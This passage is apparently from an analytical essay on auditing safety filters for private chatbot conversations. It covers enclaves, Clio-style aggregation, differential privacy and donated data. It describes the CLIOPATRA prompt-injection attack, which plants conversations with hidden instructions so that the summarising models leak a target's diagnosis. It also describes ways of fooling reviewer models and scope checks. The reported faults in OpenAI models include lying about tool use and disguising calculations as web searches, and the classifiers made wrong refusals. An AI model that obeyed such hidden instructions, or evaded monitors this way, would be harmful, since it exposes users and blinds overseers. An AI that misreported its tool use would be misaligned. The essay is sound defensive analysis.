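A limit of one label per conversation would be awkward to enforce in Meta's stateless enclave, because the software can't predict which turn will be the last. A reviewer that labelled every turn of a 20-turn conversation would release up to 80 bits. The phone could signal the end of the session, but many people will just lock the screen. A better method might be for the enclave to label only one request in a hundred, chosen at random. Most conversations would then produce no label, and few would produce more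 than one.

The bit limit also does not account for how sensitive a label is. "Missed sign of self-harm" is one of only 16 possible labels, but it would be a serious disclosure if anyone could connect it to a name. The labels would therefore have to leave the sealed environment without identities, preferably as totals.

In return, the provider would learn roughly how many refusals were wrong and in which subjects. If medical questions accounted for half the wrong refusals, for example, it could loosen that part of the filter without reading anyone's conversations. Reviewing only the refusals would also keep the workload small, since the filter in the earlier example flagged about 11,000 of 10 million conversations a day. However, Meta's rule against revealing classifier outputs currently forbids such reporting.

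### A monitoring plan that both sides sign

A fixed menu covers only the questions its designers anticipated. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) proposes a way to ask new ones. The method is mainly for companies that want zero data retention but whose provider wants to monitor for misuse. These companies have no technical way to check what the provider monitors. The provider could switch a classifier from searching conversations for weapons research to searching them for political opinions just by changing its instructions.

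Roy Rinberg's *Auditor in a box*, a longer account by one of the protocol's designers, explains how it works:

1. The company and the provider write a Plan. It specifies the data that goes in, each step of the computation and what may come out, including the exact code and the model. Both sign it.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes one of them with its attestation. The other, which decrypts, stays sealed to that software on that chip.
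3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted copy.
4. To check for something, the provider sends the enclave the Plan, the encrypted conversations and a question. A language model compares the question with the signed policy. If the question is out of scope, the enclave rejects it without running it on the conversations.
5. If the question is in scope, an open-source model reads the conversations and answers it. Further checks look for personal details and groups that are too small, and the enclave releases only the agreed output.

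Widening the scope requires new signatures from both sides. In Rinberg's worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own messages, and the provider may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The provider receives no text, only totals with a minimum group size of three.

Storing conversations inside the sealed environment greatly helps safety work because software can analyze them later, which is impossible in a stateless enclave. After one report about garlic in oil, a provider could count how many other conversations recommended keeping vegetables that way. It could also check whether a series of requests from one account added up to an attack.

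Of the two main guarantees, the limit on output size is the stronger. Fixed code enforces it, so a Plan that allows one yes-or-no answer releases at most one bit per run, whatever the model does. The other guarantee, the scope check, depends on a language model's judgement. Attestation can prove that the check ran but not that the verdict was correct, and a provider might word a question about political opinions so that it passed as a question about extremism. A Plan also needs to limit how many questions the provider may ask, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

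The evidence so far is a working prototype, which runs example Plans in a real enclave with an open model from Google's Gemma family. Rinberg gives no figures for how accurately the model classifies conversations or recognises out-of-scope questions. The demonstration lets anyone sign in as both parties, and no opponent has seriously tried to defeat it. The prototype therefore supports the claim that such a system can be built, but provides little evidence of how well the monitoring would work.

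Adapting the protocol to a service like Incognito Chat would require at least two changes. First, the enclave would have to do the encryption, because in Rinberg's version the provider handles readable text before encrypting it. Second, millions of users can't each negotiate a Plan. Meta could publish one for everybody, but users would then be accepting Meta's terms, much as they accept a privacy policy, though with proof that Meta was following them.

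Keeping encrypted logs also weakens security. Rinberg acknowledges that the arrangement is no longer zero retention, because the logs exist and could leak. An attacker who obtained the key to a stored archive could read months of conversations, while one who broke into a stateless enclave could read only those in progress.

### Proving that the checks ran

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that preventing misuse may not require anyone to collect conversations. The author wrote the essay during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. (Rinberg credits a collaborator with the initials G.Z., so the two proposals may share an author.)

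Every request would have to pass through access controls, filters and a program that records limited facts about the run, with no other route to an answer. If a filter flagged a conversation, a second sealed system with its own attested rules would receive the text and decide what to do. Users could prove they were old enough to use the service without revealing who they were. An auditor would examine the software once, then use attestation to confirm that the provider was running that version.

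This would be useful to people who don't trust the provider to keep its filters switched on. At present they have to take the provider's word, whether or not it can read conversations. Under this proposal, a provider that quietly removed a costly filter would have to run different software, which would change the attestation.

Gloria Z describes several difficulties. A program may be installed on a machine but never run, so the auditor has to confirm that every request passes through the filter. The owner of the hardware could also start a second virtual machine, without filters, beside the approved one. This wouldn't endanger Incognito Chat users, because their phones would not connect to it, but a regulator who wanted to know that a company applied safeguards to every user would need evidence about all its machines. The scheme also depends on trusting the chip makers, who hold the keys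 behind every attestation.

None of this shows whether the filter is accurate. A filter that blocked every worried parent's question would pass the audit as long as it ran on every request.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) offers a partial remedy. An auditor and a provider load a model, test questions and test code into an enclave, which runs the test and signs the score for a public register. This doesn't require the provider to reveal the model or the auditor to show the provider the questions. Users can check that the model they are talking to is the one that was tested. The same method could work for a filter, and the test set could include sensitive conversations that volunteers wouldn't want the provider's staff to read. But the score would still measure performance only on the test set, which may differ from what users of the sealed service type.

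### Who checks the reviewer?

If engineers need readable conversations to calibrate a filter, they presumably need them to calibrate a reviewing model too, so adding a reviewer might only create the same problem again. Rinberg's protocol doesn't solve it, because it assumes that the model is "a faithful classifier within distribution", meaning on conversations like those its developers prepared it for. Private conversations may not resemble those.

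But a reviewer can be useful without being very accurate. In the earlier example, it was impossible to tell from the daily total of flags whether false alarms or harm had increased. Suppose a reviewer in the enclave now labels every flag as correct or incorrect, and gets 90% of each kind right.

| | Flags that are right | Flags the reviewer labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 8.3% | 16.6% |
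| More false alarms | 2.9% | 12.3% |
| More harm | 67.6% | 64.1% |

The reviewer doubles the apparent precision on an ordinary day, but 12.3% and 64.1% are still far enough apart that the provider would know whether to loosen or tighten the filter.

If the provider knows the reviewer's error rates, it can also correct the figures:

share of flags that are right = (share labelled right − 0.1) / 0.8

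The 0.1 is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer mistakes for right ones, and the 0.8 is the 0.9 of right flags it recognises minus that 0.1. On the ordinary day, the formula corrects 16.6% back to 8.3%. But if private conversations are more confusing and the reviewer accepts 15% of wrong flags instead of 10%, it labels 21.2% of flags as right and the formula gives 14.0%, so the provider would think its filter was much more precise than it is.

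A provider can estimate those error rates by comparing the reviewer's labels with human judgements on conversations it is allowed to read, as clinicians did with the model that screened Ash's mental-health chats. Staff can also pose as users and hold conversations for which they know the right label. This tests the live system, but only on situations the staff have imagined.

Rinberg suggests appeals as another safeguard. A company that is wrongly flagged can supply missing context, or propose a second question whose answer would clear it, and the enclave evaluates either without revealing the underlying text. A public record of rejected appeals discourages people from trying one excuse after another. Rinberg argues that a wrongly flagged party always has exonerating evidence, so the designers can use a more sensitive classifier. That seems too optimistic. A company can show that a suspicious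 name belongs to one of its products, but a novelist who asks about poisons may have no evidence except the conversation itself. Appeals also can't correct cases that the reviewer should have flagged but missed.

Label-only review is weakest at detecting missed harm. In the example, 100 harmful conversations a day got past the filter, among almost 10 million. A reviewer that wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless conversations as missed harm would produce about 10,000 false labels a day. Catching all 100 real cases would raise that total by only 1%, and a small error in the estimated 0.1% would hide the increase. With labels alone, the provider couldn't be confident that the 100 cases existed, whereas people at a readable service could go through the 10,100 labelled conversations and find them.

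Some users will also try to fool the reviewer. Rinberg's protocol uses an open-source model so that both sides can inspect it, but an attacker can then practise on an identical copy. Rinberg suggests that the enclave choose at random among several models, so that an attack has to work on all of them. A reader commenting on *Auditor in a box* proposes a secret model, which would be harder to practise against. The reader notes that such a model could leak facts about the data through deliberate false alarms, and suggests a majority vote among five models from different countries. Voting would make deception and leaks harder, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the models shared.

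Training a filter inside the sealed system would also require something to indicate which refusals were wrong. Christakis and Swire mention federated learning, in which each phone calculates a small adjustment to a model from its own data and the provider receives only the combined adjustments. They call this speculative, and Meta hasn't said it plans to use it. It would let a filter train on private conversations, but if the reviewer labeled the refusals, the filter would learn the reviewer's mistakes.

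Shared mistakes matter most for failures that nobody has thought of. A reviewer that wrongly treats oil as a safe way to preserve garlic will label the dangerous recipe "nothing to report". The menu of labels could include "something unusual", and a sudden increase in that label would be a real warning. But the provider couldn't find out what was unusual without at least a short description of the subject, which needs far more than 4 bits.

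## Can aggregate statistics replace reading conversations?

A reviewing model inside an enclave may detect something unusual in a conversation, but describing it could reveal who the user is. A description of a thousand similar conversations is much safer because it can omit details particular to any one of them. Providers already rely on such descriptions to study how people use their chatbots, and some now produce them without letting anyone read the conversations.

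The best-known system is Anthropic's. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
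4. A second model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. A third model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

An analyst using Clio sees only the titles, descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group description contained private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a service with 10 million conversations a day could have processed all of them for about $4,900 a day at 2024 prices.

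### Clio without its privacy protections

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns some of these protections off so that staff can find and ban people who break the rules. Staff skip the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and they can trace a group back to the accounts in it.

In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that had all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Authorised staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Staff found another network through a complicated prompt for sexual role-play that many accounts had used. Software in a stateless enclave would miss this kind of misuse, as it would miss the parcel fraud described earlier. In both cases, investigators used Clio to find the accounts, then examined them to establish what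 was going on.

Clio has also helped with calibration. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people wanting help with their CVs, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

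Anyone tuning a filter would want to know this, and finding it out probably didn't require turning the protections off, because so many people ask for help with a CV that the group would have passed almost any minimum size. However, the comparison treated a model's scores as the correct answers, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

Clio cannot produce aggregate statistics for a sealed service because it needs stored conversations that it can read. Anthropic excludes customers with zero data retention from Clio. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is "not useful" for identifying rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

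### When nobody can check the categories

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR use Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped answers. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were "hard to catch" because nobody could read the conversations.

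Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them.

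Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which includes guidance for these teams, warns that Clio tends to exaggerate problems. It might describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic therefore advises against using the size of a group to estimate how common a harm is. The appendix repeats an earlier finding that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, but that check covered the subjects of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour.

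A safety team could easily misread a change in a group's size. If a group called "uncritical sycophancy" doubled after an update, the chatbot might have become more flattering, or Claude might have divided the conversations differently, since two runs on the same data produce different groups.

### Planting 49 conversations to expose one

A minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are genuine. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) published the first attack that exploits this weakness. They ran it on their own copy of Clio, adding invented medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis.

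If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the target's age, gender and symptom, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's conversation. Each planted conversation contains hidden instructions, first for the summarising model to copy the text unchanged, and then for the describing model to include the diagnosis from the one genuine conversation. If the attack works, the description of the group names the target's disease.

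With Claude models running Clio, the strongest version of the attack found the right diagnosis for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details. With other companies' models, it succeeded for 42% to 81% of targets. A more cautious attacker guessed only when a description clearly matched the target. With Claude models, this attacker guessed for 17% of targets and was right every time.

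The attack weakens as the sample grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to be grouped with the target's. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version exposed 26% of targets in samples of 1,000 conversations, 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because its studies use random samples. For example, if a study samples 250,000 of 300 million conversations, or one in 1,200, an attacker would have to plant about 59,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. The target's own conversation would still have only a one in 1,200 chance of being included. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the three teams' results, and they identified nobody.

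Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack, since somebody close to a study could learn its design in advance and malicious users may already send that many conversations. Anthropic is probably right that the attack is a poor way to learn about a specific person. But Anthropic's protection depends on the attack remaining inconvenient, which is not guaranteed.

The same trick could also interfere with safety work. For example, a fraud ring might hide instructions for the model that describes conversations, telling it to label the ring's messages as homework.

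### What ε and δ promise

Differential privacy protects people even if an attacker has written every other conversation in the data. It does this by adding random noise to the results, so that one person's data barely changes what anyone is likely to see. Let *P* be the chance that a system publishes a certain result when one person's data is included, and *P′* the chance when it is left out. The system is differentially private if, for every possible result or set of results,

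*P* ≤ e^ε × *P′* + δ

and the same holds with *P* and *P′* exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including a person can multiply the chance of any result by at most 2.7. The δ allows a tiny extra chance on top, such as one in 100 million. Planted conversations don't help an attacker, because the limit on the target's influence is the same whatever the other data contains.

For a simple count, the system adds a random number whose typical size is about 1/ε. The filter in the earlier example flagged 10,900 conversations on an ordinary day. If each person can add at most one flag to the total, noise with ε = 1 typically shifts the count by one or two. The provider might see 10,899 or 10,902 instead, and the rise to 31,000 on a bad day would be just as obvious. The rise would still be hard to explain, but the noise would not make it harder.

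The limit of one flag per person does matter for misuse, because someone who sends 300 variations of a forbidden request would count the same as someone who sends one. Raising the limit to 300 would fix that, but would require 300 times as much noise.

### Why rare patterns disappear

The calculation is very different for a pattern that nobody has listed in advance. Suppose a report can mention garlic in oil only if somebody in the data has asked about it. With no such users, the chance of the pattern appearing is zero. By the definition above, adding one user raises it to at most δ. Adding another multiplies that by at most e^ε and adds a further δ. After *k* users, the chance is at most

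δ(1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(*k*−1)ε) = δ(e^*k*ε − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table gives the result for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

| Users who show the pattern | Highest possible chance that it appears in the report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 15 | 1.9% |
| 18 | 38% |
| 19 | 77% |

For 19 users the formula gives more than 100%, so a second limit applies. Under the definition, the chance that the pattern stays out of the report can also shrink by at most a factor of about 2.7 with each added user. That chance is at least 62% with 18 users, so it is at least 23% with 19.

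No system that keeps this promise can do better, whatever software it uses. Even the best one would have almost no chance of detecting five users, and would need about 19 for a 50% chance. A real system may need many more.

On a large service, a failure can affect 19 users quickly. In the earlier example, a failure that happens once in a million conversations would occur ten times a day, so 19 cases would build up in two days. Someone inspecting every conversation would probably find a case within seven hours. If the threshold were the only obstacle, it would delay discovery by less than two days.

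But a provider wants regular reports, and each one weakens the privacy protection because the same person may appear in all of them. The simplest way to keep ε at 1 and δ at 10⁻⁸ over a month of daily reports is to give each day a thirtieth of both. The noise in the daily count of flags then grows to about 30, which is only 0.3% of 10,900. But the unlisted pattern now has an even chance of being discovered only if it involves more than 500 users in a single day. A single report at the end of the month could find the failure among its 300 cases, but by then people would have been getting the dangerous recipe for weeks.

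The software also has to group the cases by what they have in common. If it files the garlic recipe under "cooking" and the peppers under "home-made presents", the mistake won't show up in either group, however many users each contains.

A rare harm is much easier to count if it is already on a fixed list of labels. The presence of a label such as "missed sign of self-harm" in the report then reveals nothing about anyone, so the system can always publish a noisy total. Ten cases might appear as nine or twelve. For known harms, errors in the labels usually matter far more than the noise. The noise mainly hides rare patterns that nobody has listed, which are what edge-case detection is meant to find.

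### Google's analyst in an enclave

Google uses this kind of counting to study transcripts from Recorder, a transcription app for its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system, which uses some transcripts from people who have agreed to help improve the app. The phone encrypts each transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key-management program running in an enclave releases the key only to those programs. In another enclave, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, assigns the transcript a topic, such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The system counts the topics, adds noise with ε = 1, and releases only the totals.

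Google's developers can change the question as often as they like, because the noise protects people whatever they ask the model. They could ask whether users seem frustrated or, as Lagzdin and Ramage suggest, have a model grade the app's own summaries. A chatbot provider could use the same design to ask whether each refusal was justified. This would give it a reviewing model's labels, with a formal limit on what they reveal about anyone.

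Lagzdin and Ramage describe the protection as covering each user, but the technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), explains that the system treats every upload as separate, so someone whose phone sends ten transcripts gets weaker protection than ε = 1 suggests. A minimum number of devices per topic was planned but not yet in place. The system also doesn't stop leaks through the timing of its programs or the length of encrypted data.

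Cheu and colleagues offer two ways to count topics. One uses a fixed list, and the other lets the model propose topics and publishes only those with enough cases. Tandon (2026), in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, illustrates the second with an imaginary recording about an encounter with aliens. The system publishes totals for reminders and business meetings but not for alien encounters. This is sensible for studying a transcription app, but the unusual recording might be the one a safety team needs to know about.

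Tandon reports that the system handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch on ordinary processors, and that models with more than 20 billion parameters remain a challenge. One batch would cover only a hundredth of the example service's daily conversations, but all of its daily flags. The model is a weaker point than the batch size, because deciding whether a question about poisons comes from a novelist is much harder than telling a reminder from a business meeting. Google has not published error rates for either task.

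### How much detail survives the noise

Topic counts leave out most of what Clio's descriptions contain. Google researchers tried to retain the descriptions with a system called Urania (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025). It groups conversations with a noisy version of Clio's method and drops groups that are too small after noise is added to their size. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description from the most common keywords alone. The model isn't given the conversations at this stage, so a hidden instruction in one of them can't reach it.

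The team ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Without noise, Urania found 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. With noise, the results depended on ε, which here is the total across all stages.

| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting had a much larger ε, and so a weaker privacy guarantee, than Google's Recorder system. At ε = 17, including one conversation could in theory make a result 24 million times more likely, so the setting that kept most of the topics gave very little guaranteed privacy. Liu and colleagues suspected that the noisy grouping was leaving out particular kinds of conversation, but couldn't tell which.

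When asked to choose between Urania's descriptions and the simplified Clio's, a language model chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because common keywords make for tidy descriptions. But both kinds scored poorly when the model graded them separately, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5. A tidy description of a large group also gives no information about the small groups that have disappeared.

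Google has since used Urania on its own traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit pictures. They report about 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, and excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The groups could be surprisingly specific, such as one of people who wanted pictures of themselves crying with celebrities at night in convenience stores.

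A system with strong privacy protection can find uses that few people would have predicted, as long as they are popular. Random sampling helps make such a small ε possible, because a conversation that may not be in the sample has less influence on the result. But sampling is bad for finding rare failures. If a system samples one conversation in fifty, a failure with 19 cases will usually not be in the sample. Tucker-Ray and colleagues do not estimate how many groups they missed, and they say the noise prevented precise comparisons of some features, such as prompt length.

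In the newest comparison, *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what an analyst needs by having a language model answer questions about 838,000 WildChat conversations using only what each system had released. Their own system converts conversations into a table of categories and subcategories, then releases an artificial table with similar statistics. With ε = 1, the model answered 63% of factual questions correctly using this system, compared with 45% using the best older method and 6% using Urania.

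Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for this task, and they note that their reference answers use the same three-level structure as SHIP, which may favour it. Accuracy did not improve when they relaxed the privacy guarantee, and was 59% at ε = 10. With this much data, SHIP apparently loses more accuracy by reducing each conversation to a row of categories than by adding noise.

Two of SHIP's limitations matter for safety. When a category has too few cases to be detected through the noise, SHIP uses a language model to suggest categories that are probably missing. This restores rare subjects that the model can generate, but these are unlikely to include a failure nobody has anticipated. SHIP also did badly at recovering the order of topics in long conversations, even at ε = 10, because almost every long sequence is unique and so looks like a rare pattern even if each topic in it is common. That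 would make it hard to study the safeguards that weaken over hundreds of messages.

### Apple asks the phones

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple learns what people ask for when they create Genmoji, custom emoji made from a written prompt. Apple polls the phones of people who have agreed to share analytics, asking whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, such as "dinosaur". Each phone sometimes replaces the true answer with a random one before sending it, so nobody has to trust a server with the true answers. Apple can't tell whether any single answer is true, but it can estimate how many phones have seen the fragment because it knows how often they answer at random.

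This needs far more noise than counting inside an enclave. In the simplest version of the method, with ε = 1, a phone reports the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Across a million phones, these errors typically shift the estimated total by nearly a thousand, whereas an enclave could add noise of about one. Apple uses a more elaborate method and doesn't give its ε, but says it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. Apple presents this as a benefit because it will never learn anyone's unique prompt, but the same limit would also hide the garlic recipe.

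Polling also fails for longer text, since few people write the same email. Apple instead has a language model invent a large set of emails and sends numerical representations of them to some phones. Each phone compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, again with noise, which invented email is closest. Apple keeps the most popular ones, writes variations on them, and repeats the process.

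A chatbot provider could adapt this method to make its invented test conversations more realistic. Each phone could select the invented conversations most similar to its owner's real ones, and the provider could set its threshold using those selected most often. But phones can select only from what the provider sends them, and common kinds of conversation would be selected most, so the test set would become more typical without gaining the unusual cases that make filters fail.

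### Scam Alert: a filter tuned on counts

In 2026 Meta began testing Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp safety filter that it has to calibrate without reading the messages. The feature is so far available only to a limited group of testers, but Meta has published a technical overview. A small model on the phone checks messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. If a message looks like a scam, the user sees a warning that the sender can't see, and can block the sender, report them or continue the chat. If the warning seems wrong, the user can mark the chat as trusted to stop further warnings about it.

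Meta receives counts of how many warnings the phones showed and how many users responded by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting them. Each phone adds up its numbers and sends them to an enclave at a random time, through a relay like the one for Incognito Chat. The enclave combines the numbers from many phones, suppresses totals with too few contributors, and adds noise. It also limits how many totals it releases, so that repeated releases don't weaken the privacy protection.

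The phone checks ε, δ and the minimum group size, and sends nothing if they are too lax. Meta's overview doesn't give the values, so outsiders can't yet work out how noisy the counts are. Meta plans to show the settings to users in the app.

The counts become more useful when Meta compares two versions of the model. Each phone picks its own group at random, so Meta can't choose who gets which version. Meta has to publish each version's fingerprint in a public log before any phone can use that version. It can enlarge an experimental group but not shrink it, because otherwise someone at Meta could reduce a group to one person.

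Suppose two such groups of a million people try two versions of the model for a week. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| User blocks or reports the sender | 7,000 | 5,400 |
| User trusts the sender | 2,000 | 300 |
| User does neither | 1,000 | 300 |

Version B seems to give far fewer false alarms, since users rejected 5% of its warnings compared with 20% of version A's. Noise would hardly affect totals of this size. The users' responses are closer to a measure of precision than of the false positive rate, which Meta says they let it measure. To calculate that rate, Meta would also need to know how many harmless messages the model had checked, which isn't one of the two counts.

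Users' responses are also imperfect labels. People block strangers who are merely annoying, and someone who has fallen for a scam may mark the scammer as trusted. The most convincing scams would then look like false alarms, and a provider that trusted the counts might loosen its filter against them.

The counts are less useful for measuring missed scams, because a missed scam produces no warning to count. The random groups help a little, since both should receive about the same number of scams, so version B probably missed some 1,600 that version A would have caught. But neither version's counts include the scams that both missed. The table would be the same whether version A caught 88% of 8,000 scams that reached its group or 35% of 20,000.

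Meta trained the filter's model on scam conversations that users had reported, so it started from readable examples rather than counts. It can get more if a user who marks a chat as trusted agrees to share the last five messages received. Meta can use those examples to understand why a warning was wrong. It learns of missed scams only when someone recognises and reports them, so the training data probably contains few of the scams that victims never notice.

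Meta could build something similar for Incognito Chat. Its rule against revealing classifier outputs seems to forbid this, but Scam Alert's warnings are also classifier outputs, and Meta considers it safe to release them as noisy totals. Meta could use the same method to measure how often its assistant refuses and to test new thresholds on random groups of users.

Users' responses would be harder to interpret, however. Someone who receives a suspicious message usually wants the filter to be right, and so does a parent whose question about paracetamol is refused. Parents would probably answer honestly if they had a button for "this refusal was wrong". But someone who wants instructions for a bomb would press it too, and a person in crisis might dismiss the offer of a helpline they need. For those harms, a count of complaints could make a good filter look bad.

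## Can public, donated or simulated conversations stand in for real ones?

Engineers can count refusals in a chatbot whose conversations they cannot read, but the counts don't show what a wrong refusal looks like. For that they need readable conversations from elsewhere, and the closest source is usually another chatbot run by the same company. Meta's systems, for example, can read ordinary chats with Meta AI.

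### Readable chats from the same company

These chats are easy to borrow because the company already stores them. They are also recent, and may come from the same model. The best evidence of how well one set of chats predicts behaviour in another comes from OpenAI, which replays old conversations with a new model. Its researchers first wrote about these production evaluations in December 2025. Their June 2026 paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports how accurate the forecasts were.

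To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the team replayed people's conversations with GPT-5.2. Automated graders checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use. After the release, the same graders scored GPT-5.4's real replies. The team also made forecasts in hindsight for earlier GPT-5 models.

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a kind of misbehaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. When rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the team could compare them with an older method. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, because many rates had barely changed. The worst forecast was for calculator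 hacking, the fault described earlier in which the model pretends that a calculation is a web search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any mismatch with the real record had to come from the replay software. Most of the largest errors came from the software. Changes in what people asked between releases would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category.

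That is encouraging for a company that wants to use one service's conversations to tune another. But both sets of conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT use and excluded temporary chats, so the experiment measured only a change over time. The difference between open and private chats could be much larger.

The products differ too. Christakis and Swire note that Incognito Chat accepts only text. Someone with a rash has to describe it instead of sending a photograph, and explain it again the next day because the chat keeps no history. A filter tuned on ordinary chats would have had fewer such descriptions in its tuning data.

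### When people choose privacy for a reason

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 open conversations and 1 in 2,000 confidential ones. A provider tunes a filter on open traffic, where it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Suppose, generously, that the filter works just as well on the confidential service. The table shows the results for a million conversations.

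| | Provider's expectation, from open chats | Confidential chats |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 500 |
| Right flags | 90 | 450 |
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 8% | 31% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 50 |

The provider underestimates both the harm and the number of missed cases by a factor of five, and it probably also sets the wrong threshold. On open traffic it accepts about 11 false alarms for each real case, but the same filter produces only about two on the confidential service. If 11 is acceptable, the provider could lower the threshold on the confidential service and catch some of the 50 conversations it misses there.

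Statisticians often correct this kind of bias by reweighting, which means counting some conversations more than once so that the sample resembles the population of interest. If the provider sorts conversations by subject, it estimates

harm rate in confidential chats = sum over subjects of (share of confidential chats on the subject × harm rate for the subject in open chats)

Suppose 10% of open chats concern sensitive subjects such as health, sex or debt, and all the harm happens in those chats, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The overall rate for open chats is then 1 in 10,000. The confidential rate of 1 in 2,000 could arise in several ways.

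| Why confidential chats are more harmful | Share on sensitive subjects | Harm rate within those subjects | Harmful chats per million | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People raise sensitive subjects more often | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| People who mean harm prefer privacy | 10% | 1 in 200 | 500 | 100 |
| Some of both | 20% | 1 in 400 | 500 | 200 |

If people only raise sensitive subjects more often in private chats, the provider can correct its estimate by giving each sensitive open chat five times the weight. If instead people who mean harm prefer privacy, the mix of subjects is the same in both services, so reweighting changes nothing and the estimate remains five times too low. Reweighting corrects only for differences the provider can observe, and intentions are hard to observe even in readable chats.

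The provider also needs to know what share of conversations each subject accounts for. An enclave could release noisy totals by subject, much as Google's Recorder system does, but Meta's white paper lists no such export. No company seems to have published a comparison of what people ask in private and ordinary modes, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is most accurate.

### Conversations that people agree to share

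A provider could ask people who use the private mode to donate some of their chats. If 20,000 people each donated one, the sample would include about ten harmful conversations if the rate were 1 in 2,000, but only about two if it were 1 in 10,000. Even a sample this small would usually distinguish the two rates.

People may be least willing to donate the conversations that matter most. Suppose 1% of users with harmless chats donate them, but only 0.2% of users with harmful ones do. The 20,000 donations would again contain about two harmful chats, and the private service would look as safe as the open one. The provider could not detect the difference in donation rates from the donations alone.

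A provider could recruit people who agree in advance to share everything they type for a month. This should help because they couldn't hold back the embarrassing parts afterwards. But they may write more carefully because they know someone will read it, and people with something to hide can still refuse to join. Recruiting them would probably also cost money, while a button for donating a chat when it ends costs almost nothing.

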